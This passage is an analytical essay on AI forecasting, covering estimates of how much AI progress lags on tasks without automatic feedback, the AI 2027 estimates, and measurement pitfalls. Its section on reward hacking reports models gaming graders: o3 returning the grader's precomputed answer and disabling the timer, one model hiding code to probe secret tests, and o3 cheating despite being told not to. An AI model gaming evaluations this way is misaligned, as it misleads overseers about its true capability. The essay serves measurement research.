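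Nobody appears to have run this full experiment. *SimuVerity* comes close to the AI half, but it tested only one model on ten selected tasks and had no human participants. Running only the AI half would cost much less than running the full experiment. It could show whether the raw gap is growing, but not whether people lose as much performance without automatic feedback.

Even the full experiment would measure only the value of feedback during an attempt. All the models would already have trained on tasks with automatic scores, and hiding the timer from a model doesn't undo its practice at making programs faster. To measure the value of feedback in training, developers would have to train copies of the same model with and without those scores, as Yin and colleagues did with small models, and then test both on work that neither had practised.

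## How many months did forecasters estimate, and how much does it change their dates?

The best-known estimates of the feedback gap come from the research behind AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each estimated the gap, and so did professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch. These are their figures, in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate:

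| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 |

The ranges are more informative than the medians. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the gap was under a month and a 10% chance that it was nearly four years or more.

### The milestones

The forecasters predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

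Lifland and Jurkovic called their preferred model "benchmarks and gaps". It starts when AI averages 1.5 on RE-Bench, which they took to be about what the best human could score in eight hours. It then estimates the months between successive milestones, each strictly harder than the one before.

Just before the feedback gap, AI can complete month-long software projects in codebases of more than 500,000 lines, succeeding 80% of the time at a human's cost and speed. It gets clear instructions, unit tests and other reliable feedback. To cross the gap, it must do the same projects without the tests and with only a vague description of what to deliver.

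This milestone therefore removes both the tests and the clear instructions. A vague request would slow people down too, and the forecasters didn't estimate how much of the gap came from each change.

The table shows all the median gaps.

| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
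| No tests and a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The feedback gap makes up about 14% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 25% of FutureSearch's. It is the largest reason that FutureSearch's total is so much higher than the other two.

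### How Lifland got six months

Lifland multiplied three guesses:

- Taking away best-of-k and other feedback during RE-Bench tasks would set AI back by 1 to 18 months.
- That covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, "so multiply by 2 to 10".
- AI that can already do huge coding projects will have covered 50% to 90% of the distance, which leaves 10% to 50%.

Suppose each range is the 80% range of a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and that the three are independent. The median of each is then the square root of its lower bound times its upper bound, and the medians multiply:

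median = √(1 × 18) × √(2 × 10) × √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2 months

On a logarithmic scale, the half-widths of the three guesses' ranges are half the natural logarithms of 18, 5 and 5, or 1.45, 0.80 and 0.80. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.84, which corresponds to a factor of 6.3 in each direction. The result is 4.2 months with a range of 0.7 to 27, below the published 6 months and 0.8 to 45. Correlation between the guesses can't explain the lower median, because it would change only the width of the range.

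The "10" in the second step is probably a mistake. If removing best-of-k covers 50% of the distance, the whole distance is 2 times as long, and if it covers 5%, the whole distance is 20 times as long. With a multiplier of 2 to 20, the calculation gives 6.0 months, with a range of 0.8 to 45, so the published estimate does follow from Lifland's reasoning. Lifland had asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the guesses, and it apparently used the percentages.

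The inputs are still guesses. Lifland's intuition was that AI able to do difficult long projects with good feedback wouldn't find vaguer projects much harder, since long projects contain many vague sub-tasks. But Lifland had also repeatedly seen benchmark scores rise faster than expected while real-world effects fell short of expectations. One possible reason was that AI was improving at checkable tasks largely by trying many things and keeping what worked.

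### How Jurkovic got three

Jurkovic guessed that best-of-k was worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and that this was about a third of the total effect of feedback, which makes the total 12 to 24 months. AI that can do very long projects with millions of lines of code would probably have already made half of that progress, leaving 6 to 12 months. The final estimate was lower, at 3 months.

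The model's choice of distribution accounts for some of the drop. A range of 6 to 12 months gives a median of about 8.5. Jurkovic wanted a wider range, and lowered the bottom in particular, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might transfer well to other tasks. But in a lognormal distribution, lowering the bottom of the range also lowers the median. With the top at 18 months, a bottom of 4 gives a median of 8.5, and a bottom of 0.5 gives a median of 3. A forecaster who thinks transfer might be excellent, but probably isn't, can't express that well with this kind of curve.

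Jurkovic also used METR's messiness data as a second check. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate was about 60%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level on tidier tasks in November 2023, 15 months earlier. On messy tasks longer than an hour, the best rate was about 10%, from o1 in December 2024, and GPT-4o had passed that level on tidier tasks seven months earlier. Jurkovic considered the longer tasks more relevant. Halving the seven months for ground already covered, as in the first calculation, would give 3.5 months, close to the final estimate.

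This second opinion is weak evidence about feedback, because messiness includes many difficulties besides a lack of feedback. A success rate near 10% also depends on very few successes, so the matching date could easily have been several months earlier or later.

### Why FutureSearch expected a longer gap

FutureSearch's figure combines the views of two forecasters. They thought planning was the key skill, and that the lack of feedback could become the main bottleneck if AI had reached the earlier milestones without becoming a strong planner. They noted scepticism that human-level planning would arrive soon without easily obtained feedback to train on. They also cited the RE-Bench agents' reliance on tuning settings to improve the score.

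Their other reasons concern organisations more than feedback. An AI working from a vague description has to remember and weigh the preferences of dozens of people, who may not state them clearly and may change their minds. It also has to understand the company's goals as markets and technology change. These obstacles are plausible, but a unit test wouldn't remove them. Some of the difference between 18.3 months and the other estimates probably comes from this broader reading of the milestone.

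The model draws each gap from a lognormal distribution based on the gap's 80% range. For a range of 1.7 to 58 months, that distribution has a median of about 9.9 months. If the simulation used only the range, it gave missing feedback roughly half the weight that FutureSearch's stated median implies.

Lifland and Jurkovic were also less optimistic about feedback than their medians of 3 and 6 months suggest. Before discounting, Lifland's guesses multiply to about 27 months and Jurkovic's to about 17. The medians are lower mainly because both forecasters discounted for the progress they expected AI to make in coping with poor feedback on the way to month-long projects.

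### From months of progress to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic combined the gaps by running many simulations, each with its own value for every gap, rather than by adding the medians. For each simulation, the program drew a set of numbers from bell curves with a correlation of 0.7, converted each number to a percentile, and used the gap at that percentile. A simulation with a long feedback gap therefore tended to have other long gaps too. If one gap was in the longest tenth of its distribution, another had a nearly 50% chance of being in the longest tenth of its own, compared with 10% if the gaps were independent.

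The forecasters did this because they thought the skills were probably hard for related reasons. Doing so makes both very early and very late dates more likely. Even alone, the feedback gap has a long tail. Lifland's distribution for it has a mean of about 21 months, more than three times its median, and a 90th percentile of 45 months, which is longer than the sum of Lifland's seven median gaps. The median of a sum of such skewed distributions is usually higher than the sum of their medians, so the percentages above are only a rough guide to how much each gap matters.

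The simulation then shortened the total, because AI was supposed to speed up its own development. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, algorithmic progress is 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, it was meant to be 1.87 times as fast:

speed = 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) ≈ 1.87

They assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and computing for the other half. If computing keeps growing at the same rate, AI progress at the halfway point is (1.87 + 1) / 2, or about 1.4 times the 2024 rate. In Lifland's list, the feedback gap begins almost exactly at that point. Lifland's six months would therefore take about four calendar months, Jurkovic's three would take about two, and FutureSearch's 18.3 would take about 13.

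By this rough calculation, leaving out the feedback gap would have moved Lifland's median date from December 2028 to about August 2028. The actual simulation would probably show a somewhat bigger shift because of the long tail. For FutureSearch, whose median was 2032, the gap added about a year.

### Criticisms and corrections

Several critics doubted that anyone could list the gaps in advance. People have often thought that a successful AI system lacked only a few of the abilities needed for general intelligence, then discovered more gaps once it gained those. The AI 2027 list, for example, left out the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that a superhuman coder doesn't much need this ability and that AI already had some of it, but he accepted the warning from history. The model included a gap for "unknown unknowns", with medians of 3 to 14.7 months, but forecasters have even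 less evidence for that number than for the others.

The most detailed critique came from a computational physicist who read the model's code. Much of it concerned how time horizons grow. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or at a fraction of a second. The critic also found that the simulation didn't use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would reach 1.5. As for the gaps, nobody could validate guesses about a technology that didn't exist yet.

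The AI 2027 team corrected several errors, paid the critic $500, and agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. But they defended using judgment where data were missing, because the alternative was to leave out things that obviously mattered. This is a reasonable defence of including a feedback gap, since setting it to zero would be a worse guess, but it doesn't make the six-month estimate more reliable. In December 2025, the team added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

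The corrections moved the dates more than the feedback gap did. Lifland's May 2025 update moved the model's median from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, accounted for about eight months. In December, the team disclosed a programming mistake that had exaggerated the speed-up from AI. At the halfway point in the example, the program calculated a speed of 3.06 instead of 1.87, so a six-month gap would have taken about three calendar months instead of four. Over the whole forecast, the mistake had made the median about nine months too early. Neither round of corrections changed the estimates of the feedback gap.

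### From a separate gap to a longer horizon

AI 2027 already accounted for missing feedback in another way. In a simpler model, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought the AI would need an 80% horizon of about six months on real work, but raised this to 10 years on METR's tasks. Lifland guessed that the most important reason for the increase was poor feedback in real work. Another reason was that the people METR timed weren't the best in their field and didn't know the code.

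A twentyfold increase is 4.3 doublings, which would take about 19 months at the forecasters' assumed rate of 4.5 months per doubling. Those 19 months cover much more than feedback. Jurkovic made no such adjustment and required only 1.5 months.

In December 2025, the team replaced both models with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has no separate feedback gap. It predicts when an "automated coder" could replace a company's whole coding staff. The team again chose the required time horizon, and any allowance for missing feedback in coding is part of that choice. Research taste, which includes choosing directions and learning from experiments, has its own stage after coding, so much of the least checkable work is modeled separately.

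The new model's date for full coding automation is about three to five years later than the old models' dates, but feedback wasn't the reason. Lifland attributes about two years of a five-year difference to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is automated, one to slower growth in computing and staff, one to the computing that experiments need, and one to various parameter changes.

Using a required horizon to account for everything makes the model simpler, but the horizon is very hard to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wondered whether one month at 80% success would be enough or whether AI would need 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice shifts the forecast date by nearly three and a half years.

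Kokotajlo soon lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). That is a reduction of 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time, which is as long as Lifland's entire feedback gap. This change and faster measured progress together moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

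METR's own forecasting model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), would reflect slow progress on tasks without feedback differently, as a slower rise in the share of research tasks that AI can automate. The model estimates how that share rises with effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Slower automation is one of the two changes that delay METR's date the most, and METR considers the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks a key uncertainty.

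### Measuring help with real work

By August 2026, the AI Futures team was looking for a better forecasting method than estimating a required horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew which horizon meant full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon did. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work because of AI.

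Their simplest uplift model assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. If that quantity doubles every D months, the time until automation is

months = D × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

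The method accounts for missing feedback without estimating it. If AI is bad at coding work that nobody can easily check, engineers have to do that work themselves, which lowers the uplift. The forecaster also no longer needs to compare benchmark tasks with real ones.

But uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate it. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months instead of 21, and an uplift of 4 gives 13. This 20-month difference is larger than most estimates of the feedback gap.

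Assuming steady growth could also hide the problem. Engineers probably hand over the easy-to-check work first, so early gains may come quickly and later ones slowly. The lag would then appear as a slowdown that isn't visible in the past trend.

In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as they technically could.

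### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario on quantitative measures. A preliminary analysis in July raised this estimate to about 75%.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the team's view. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress at the company 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The authors now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using such an AI, so the AI has to do the unscored parts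 of research as well as the coding.

Several simple methods supported the new date. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the main model's simulations that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Requiring them to also match a lower speed-up in May moved the median later.

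None of these methods includes a separate allowance for missing feedback, and the omission matters more here than it did for coding. METR measured the faster pace on well-specified tasks. The extrapolation of research taste depends on the recent pace of AI progress and on how quickly taste improves as AI gets better in general. The team had estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI moved through the range of human ability on various measures. If taste improves more slowly than abilities that are easy to score, a faster pace on well-specified tasks moves up the arrival of a superhuman researcher by less than the forecast assumes.

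The authors wrote quickly because they considered the result urgent, and warned of possible errors. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions to METR's report, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Greenblatt's longer lag and earlier dates

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to think during 2026 that the lag was larger than expected and that AI would automate research sooner.

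In late 2025, Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction that AI would match Nobel Prize winners by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimates time horizons on AI companies' internal engineering tasks by halving METR's figures. Greenblatt expected a large gap between AI mastering benchmarks such as RE-Bench and fully automating engineering. At the pace of the time, closing that gap seemed unlikely to take less than a year and could plausibly take a few years.

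By April 2026, Greenblatt had changed these numbers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon was between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That was about 20 times METR's horizon, whereas Greenblatt had expected a ratio of about 4. Horizons on internal tasks at AI companies were a half to a third as long as METR's.

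At the 3.5-month doubling time that Greenblatt gives for 2025, a ratio of 20 is worth about 15 months, and a ratio of 2 or 3 is worth another 3.5 to 5.5. Greenblatt concludes that there are three levels of difficulty:

1. The agent can check its own work as it goes.
2. A developer can check the work for training or grading, but the agent can't easily check it.
3. The work is hard for anyone to check.

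The step from the first level to the second seemed much larger than the one from the second to the third. If so, a score the agent can use while it works matters more than a score for trainers or evaluators.

Greenblatt's explanation is that the agent can write a set of tests and keep improving its work against them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests reveal many of them before they do much damage. Greenblatt thinks horizons on these tasks are growing faster than exponentially because an agent that can always notice and repair its mistakes could in principle work for as long as a project needs.

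Greenblatt tried this with an agent system built around current models. On two huge software projects that might have taken people 3 to 30 years, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work after an hour or two of written guidance. The code was poor, and the agents often set bad priorities or stopped too early. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

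The research task was also easy and cheap to check, so missing feedback can't explain why the agents did so much worse on it. It required improving something that people had already optimised well, and the agents ran out of good ideas. Some of the twentyfold ratio must have the same cause, because Greenblatt's category leaves out tasks that need new ideas, while METR's tasks were harder to improve step by step. Large software projects are also easy to divide into pieces that workers can complete without understanding the whole project, which would help an agent even without a score. The 15 months is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of checkability. It also depends heavily on one person's judgment of projects that Greenblatt chose not to describe.

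Even so, the experience counts against the discount in the AI 2027 estimates. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that an AI able to complete very long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. Greenblatt's agents relied largely on tests to do months of work, and their judgment was still poor. Lifland had worried about this possibility in 2025. If long projects teach AI less about working without feedback than the two forecasters assumed, their estimates should be closer to the 17 and 27 months they had before the discount.

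Greenblatt thinks judgment is improving much more slowly than agents' general abilities. Judgment doesn't seem to carry over well between fields, so in fields where developers don't do much reinforcement learning, it has to come mostly from pretraining. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining is improving at a half to a third of the overall pace. At that rate, the lag on judgment would grow by six to eight months every year. A large increase in pretraining could narrow the difference.

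Nevertheless, Greenblatt roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He did so because AI had become more capable than expected, and its success on checkable projects might speed up research even if people still had to supply the ideas. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from research that doesn't need great taste, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment could help a lot. But most AI research needs either expensive experiments to check an idea or judgment to interpret the results, so companies might quickly hit another bottleneck.

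A larger feedback gap can go with an earlier date for the superhuman coder. If the gap is large because AI has become unexpectedly good at checkable work, that work may also help close the gap. In the AI 2027 model, however, a longer gap always makes the superhuman coder arrive later.

### Patel and Erdil

Other researchers sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap, citing it as a reason to expect a longer wait for an AI that can do a research intern's work. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that AI can move a large program to a new programming language in a week but still struggles to do original research from start to finish.

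Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

But mathematics has proof checkers. Applying its pace to AI research requires assuming that skills transfer well or that AI research is checkable enough for the same methods to work. The second assumption is fairly good for making training faster, because a researcher can measure the result, but much weaker for choosing which expensive experiment to run.

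In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate from November 27, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later median date for full automation, 2040, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI 2027 estimates of the feedback gap are far too small to explain the difference between Erdil and Patel. Even the top of FutureSearch's range, 58 months, is less than five years, and AI would cross the gap faster if it sped up its own development. Someone who expects full automation in 2040 must think either that the lag on unchecked work is much longer than any of these forecasters thought likely, or that something else will hold AI back.

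## What could make these estimates wrong?

Estimates of the feedback gap usually compare different tasks, which also differ in ways other than feedback. The scores also contain errors, and there are few tasks and model generations to average over. Some of these problems could shift an estimate by a year or more.

### Other difficulties that come with missing feedback

Tasks without feedback also tend to be vaguer, longer, more social and more dependent on context. Witkin notes that METR lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, and that automatic scoring is only one of them. A comparison between a benchmark and real work therefore reflects all five differences, not just the lack of automatic scoring.

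Suppose an AI succeeds on 60% of tasks when it has a visible score, a clear request and code of a familiar kind. Removing the score divides its odds of success by 1.5. A vague request divides them by 2, and unfamiliar code divides them by 2 again. If a year of progress triples the odds, the difficulties add up like this:

| Task | Odds | Success rate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, clear request, familiar code | 1.5 | 60% | 0 months |
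| No score | 1.0 | 50% | 4 months |
| No score, vague request | 0.5 | 33% | 12 months |
| No score, vague request, unfamiliar code | 0.25 | 20% | 20 months |

A forecaster who sees only the top and bottom rows will estimate a feedback gap of 20 months, but the missing score accounts for about four of those months.

Other differences between tasks can easily produce a gap this large. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly, which a better scoring function wouldn't fix. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, this gap equals a lag of 19 to 24 months, slightly more than the 18 months implied by Naam's 33-fold ratio for OpenAI.

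When other causes are bundled with missing feedback, the feedback gap usually looks too large. But correcting for them can make the estimate too small, because an agent can use tests to learn what the user wants as well as whether it has succeeded. Given a vague request and good tests, an agent can work out much of the missing detail from the tests it fails. Removing the score might then divide the odds of success on vague tasks by 3 rather than 1.5, which would make the gap on those tasks 12 months. The feedback gap may therefore differ between clear and vague requests.

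### Scores inflated by reward hacking

Reward hacking raises scores on automatically graded tasks without a matching rise in useful work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 did this on RE-Bench. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled a function the grader needed to measure running time.

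METR detected hacking by o3 in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its time-horizon tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different agent setup for them. If access to the scoring function is the main reason, agents that can see their score also have more opportunity to cheat, so undetected hacking would mostly raise the scores with feedback and make the gap between scores with and without feedback look too large.

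The effect on a success rate depends on what evaluators do with the hacked runs. METR found that many hacking attempts failed, so suppose that 26 of the 39 hacked runs passed, along with 38 honest ones:

| Treatment of hacked runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept their scores | 64 / 128 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 38 / 89 | 43% |
| Count them as failures | 38 / 128 | 30% |

The difference between a 50% and a 30% success rate equals about nine months of progress if the odds of success triple each year. The right figure depends on how often the model would have succeeded without hacking in the runs where it hacked. Counting those runs as failures assumes that it never would have, which can make the gap look too small. Leaving them out assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in its other runs. That assumption is hard to defend when the hacking is concentrated in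 a few tasks. For example, o3 hacked in all 21 of its runs on one RE-Bench task.

By 2026, this choice could dominate a result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the secret tests. METR calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

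| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, which amounts to more than 16 months of progress at the current doubling time. METR considered none of the three reliable. Other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, so the 270-hour figure is implausible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder. If Sol was about as capable as Mythos Preview, counting its cheating as failure made it look roughly two months less advanced than it was.

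METR normally counts detected cheating as failure, so its results could be inflated mainly by hacks it misses. It once compared two ways of detecting hacks in runs by an older Claude model. Checking unusually high scores found three hacks, and having a language model read the records found four. Two were found by both methods, making five in total. If the methods miss hacks independently, the expected total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six, so both missed about one. Five known cases are too few for a good estimate, and subtle hacks could easily escape both methods.

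Researchers can't solve this by asking the model not to cheat. METR added "Please do not cheat" to the instructions for the task that o3 always hacked, and o3 still planned to hack in 80% of 20 attempts, the same share as before. METR knew of only one similar case of cheating among the people it had timed, so hacking also distorts comparisons between AI and people.

Similar behaviour can also affect work that people judge. METR expects it wherever training rewards a model for convincing a judge, and a persuasive but poor research plan is harder to detect than a disabled timer. Undetected cases would raise scores on tasks without automatic feedback, making the gap between these and tasks with automatic feedback look smaller than it is.

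### When graders disagree

In METR's follow-up study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Random errors could produce this level of agreement. If half of all proposed changes are good and each reviewer misjudges a random 20% of them, a second reviewer will accept 68% of the changes the first one accepted. The maintainers may instead have been consistently stricter than the original reviewers.

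With a random error rate of 20%, the measured success rate is

measured rate = 0.2 + 0.6 × true rate

Grading errors can make the effect of feedback look smaller than it is. Suppose people grade the same tasks under both conditions, and they mark 20% of successes as failures and 20% of failures as successes. If the AI's true success rate is 60% with feedback and 40% without, the measured rates are 56% and 44%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12. If the odds of success triple each year, a gap of nine months shrinks to about five.

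More often, a program grades the tasks with feedback and people grade the rest, so most of the noise is on one side. Its effect then depends on how good the AI is:

| True success rate | Rate measured with 20% random error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 90% | 74% |

Noise in the judging raises low success rates and lowers high ones, so it hides part of the gap when models are weak and can create one when they are strong. A model that truly succeeds on 90% of both kinds of task would seem to succeed on only 74% of the judged ones, which would look like a lag of about a year. The measured gap would therefore grow as models improved, even if there were no real gap.

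Errors in one direction simply shift the estimated gap. Reviewers who reject good work but rarely accept bad work make the gap look too large. It looks too small when model judges often accept bad work. The language model judge described earlier, which accepted about a third of wrong mathematics answers, would considerably overrate a weak model.

Evaluators can correct for such errors if they know the error rates. With random errors of 20%, they would subtract 0.2 from the measured rate and divide the result by 0.6. To estimate the error rate, they could have several experts independently grade the same sample of work. This method doesn't help when experts disagree about what good work is, as they may with philosophical arguments or research directions.

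### Where evaluators and developers put their effort

Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of work. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two, which could favour work where people already expect rapid progress. METR also has to be able to grade the tasks. Developers can train on anything that a program can grade, so a benchmark will tend to overestimate performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which METR considers hard to achieve.

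*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, argues that this affected the best-known trend in AI. The leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of those tasks came from cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and METR had published descriptions of them. A developer that trained heavily on those subjects for commercial reasons would lengthen its model's time horizon without improving the model's other work as much.

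One result suggests how much a developer's effort can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were only six of these, and most were cybersecurity contests. The critique suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models to hack computers. If so, Claude lagged on these tasks, despite their excellent automatic feedback, because Anthropic had chosen not to pursue them.

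AI's progress in other fields can lag behind its progress in programming partly because developers put less effort into them. Suppose the lag is eight months in a neglected field where a program can score AI's work, and 12 months in an equally neglected field where a program can't. Neglect would explain eight of the 12 months, and missing feedback only four. A forecaster who compared the unscored field directly with programming would attribute all 12 months to missing feedback.

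An estimate of 12 months might describe the present lag correctly, but it would be a poor guide to the future. The lag could shrink quickly if developers spent more on the neglected field. GDPval scores rose quickly even though people judged the results. But the lag would grow if developers put even more effort into programming because it pays so well.

Controlled training experiments avoid much of this problem. Yin and colleagues gave each copy of a small model the same amount of reinforcement learning, so commercial priorities couldn't explain the differences between the copies. Nobody outside the leading companies can run such experiments on the models that matter most to forecasts.

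### Few tasks and wide intervals

METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress at the current rate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The gap between those two figures equals nearly five months of progress.

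The uncertainty was so large because Opus 4.6 could do many of the hardest tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in that version of METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Adding long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so having one person try a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to spend weeks on it. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November reduce this problem but can't solve it for long if horizons keep growing tenfold a year.

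Small differences in score also produce large differences in time horizon. According to a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus had roughly twice the time horizon. If a five-point increase doubles the horizon, a grading error that raises the average score by five points makes progress look 3.6 months further ahead than it is.

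The curve that METR fits to the results can also distort the horizons. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's record to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had flattened the curve, which lengthened the 50% horizon and shortened the 80% horizon. A forecaster who compares 80% horizons, as Naam did, could therefore underestimate the benchmark's lead over real work by up to one doubling.

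The suite also mixes tasks with and without a visible score. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks it had made public, which include all five RE-Bench tasks, the horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, where agents can check their scores as they work. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. A few tasks with visible scores thus made the model look nearly three months more advanced. METR's overall horizon falls between the horizons with and without a visible score, so using it as the figure "with feedback" makes the gap look too small.

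A comparison of two horizons has the errors of both. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. The estimated gap could therefore be about five months too long or too short. This matters more for a gap of six months, which could be anywhere from 1 to 11, than for a gap of 18. Using the same tasks under both conditions would greatly reduce the error, because an unusually hard task would then lower both horizons.

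Converting a ratio into months also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tests this with 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

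Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks is 16 minutes, which is inside this flat region. If those tasks follow the same pattern, getting from 16 minutes to 30 would take very little AI progress. Only the 18-fold increase from 30 minutes to nine hours would take much time, so the lag would be about 15 months instead of 18.

### Level and trend

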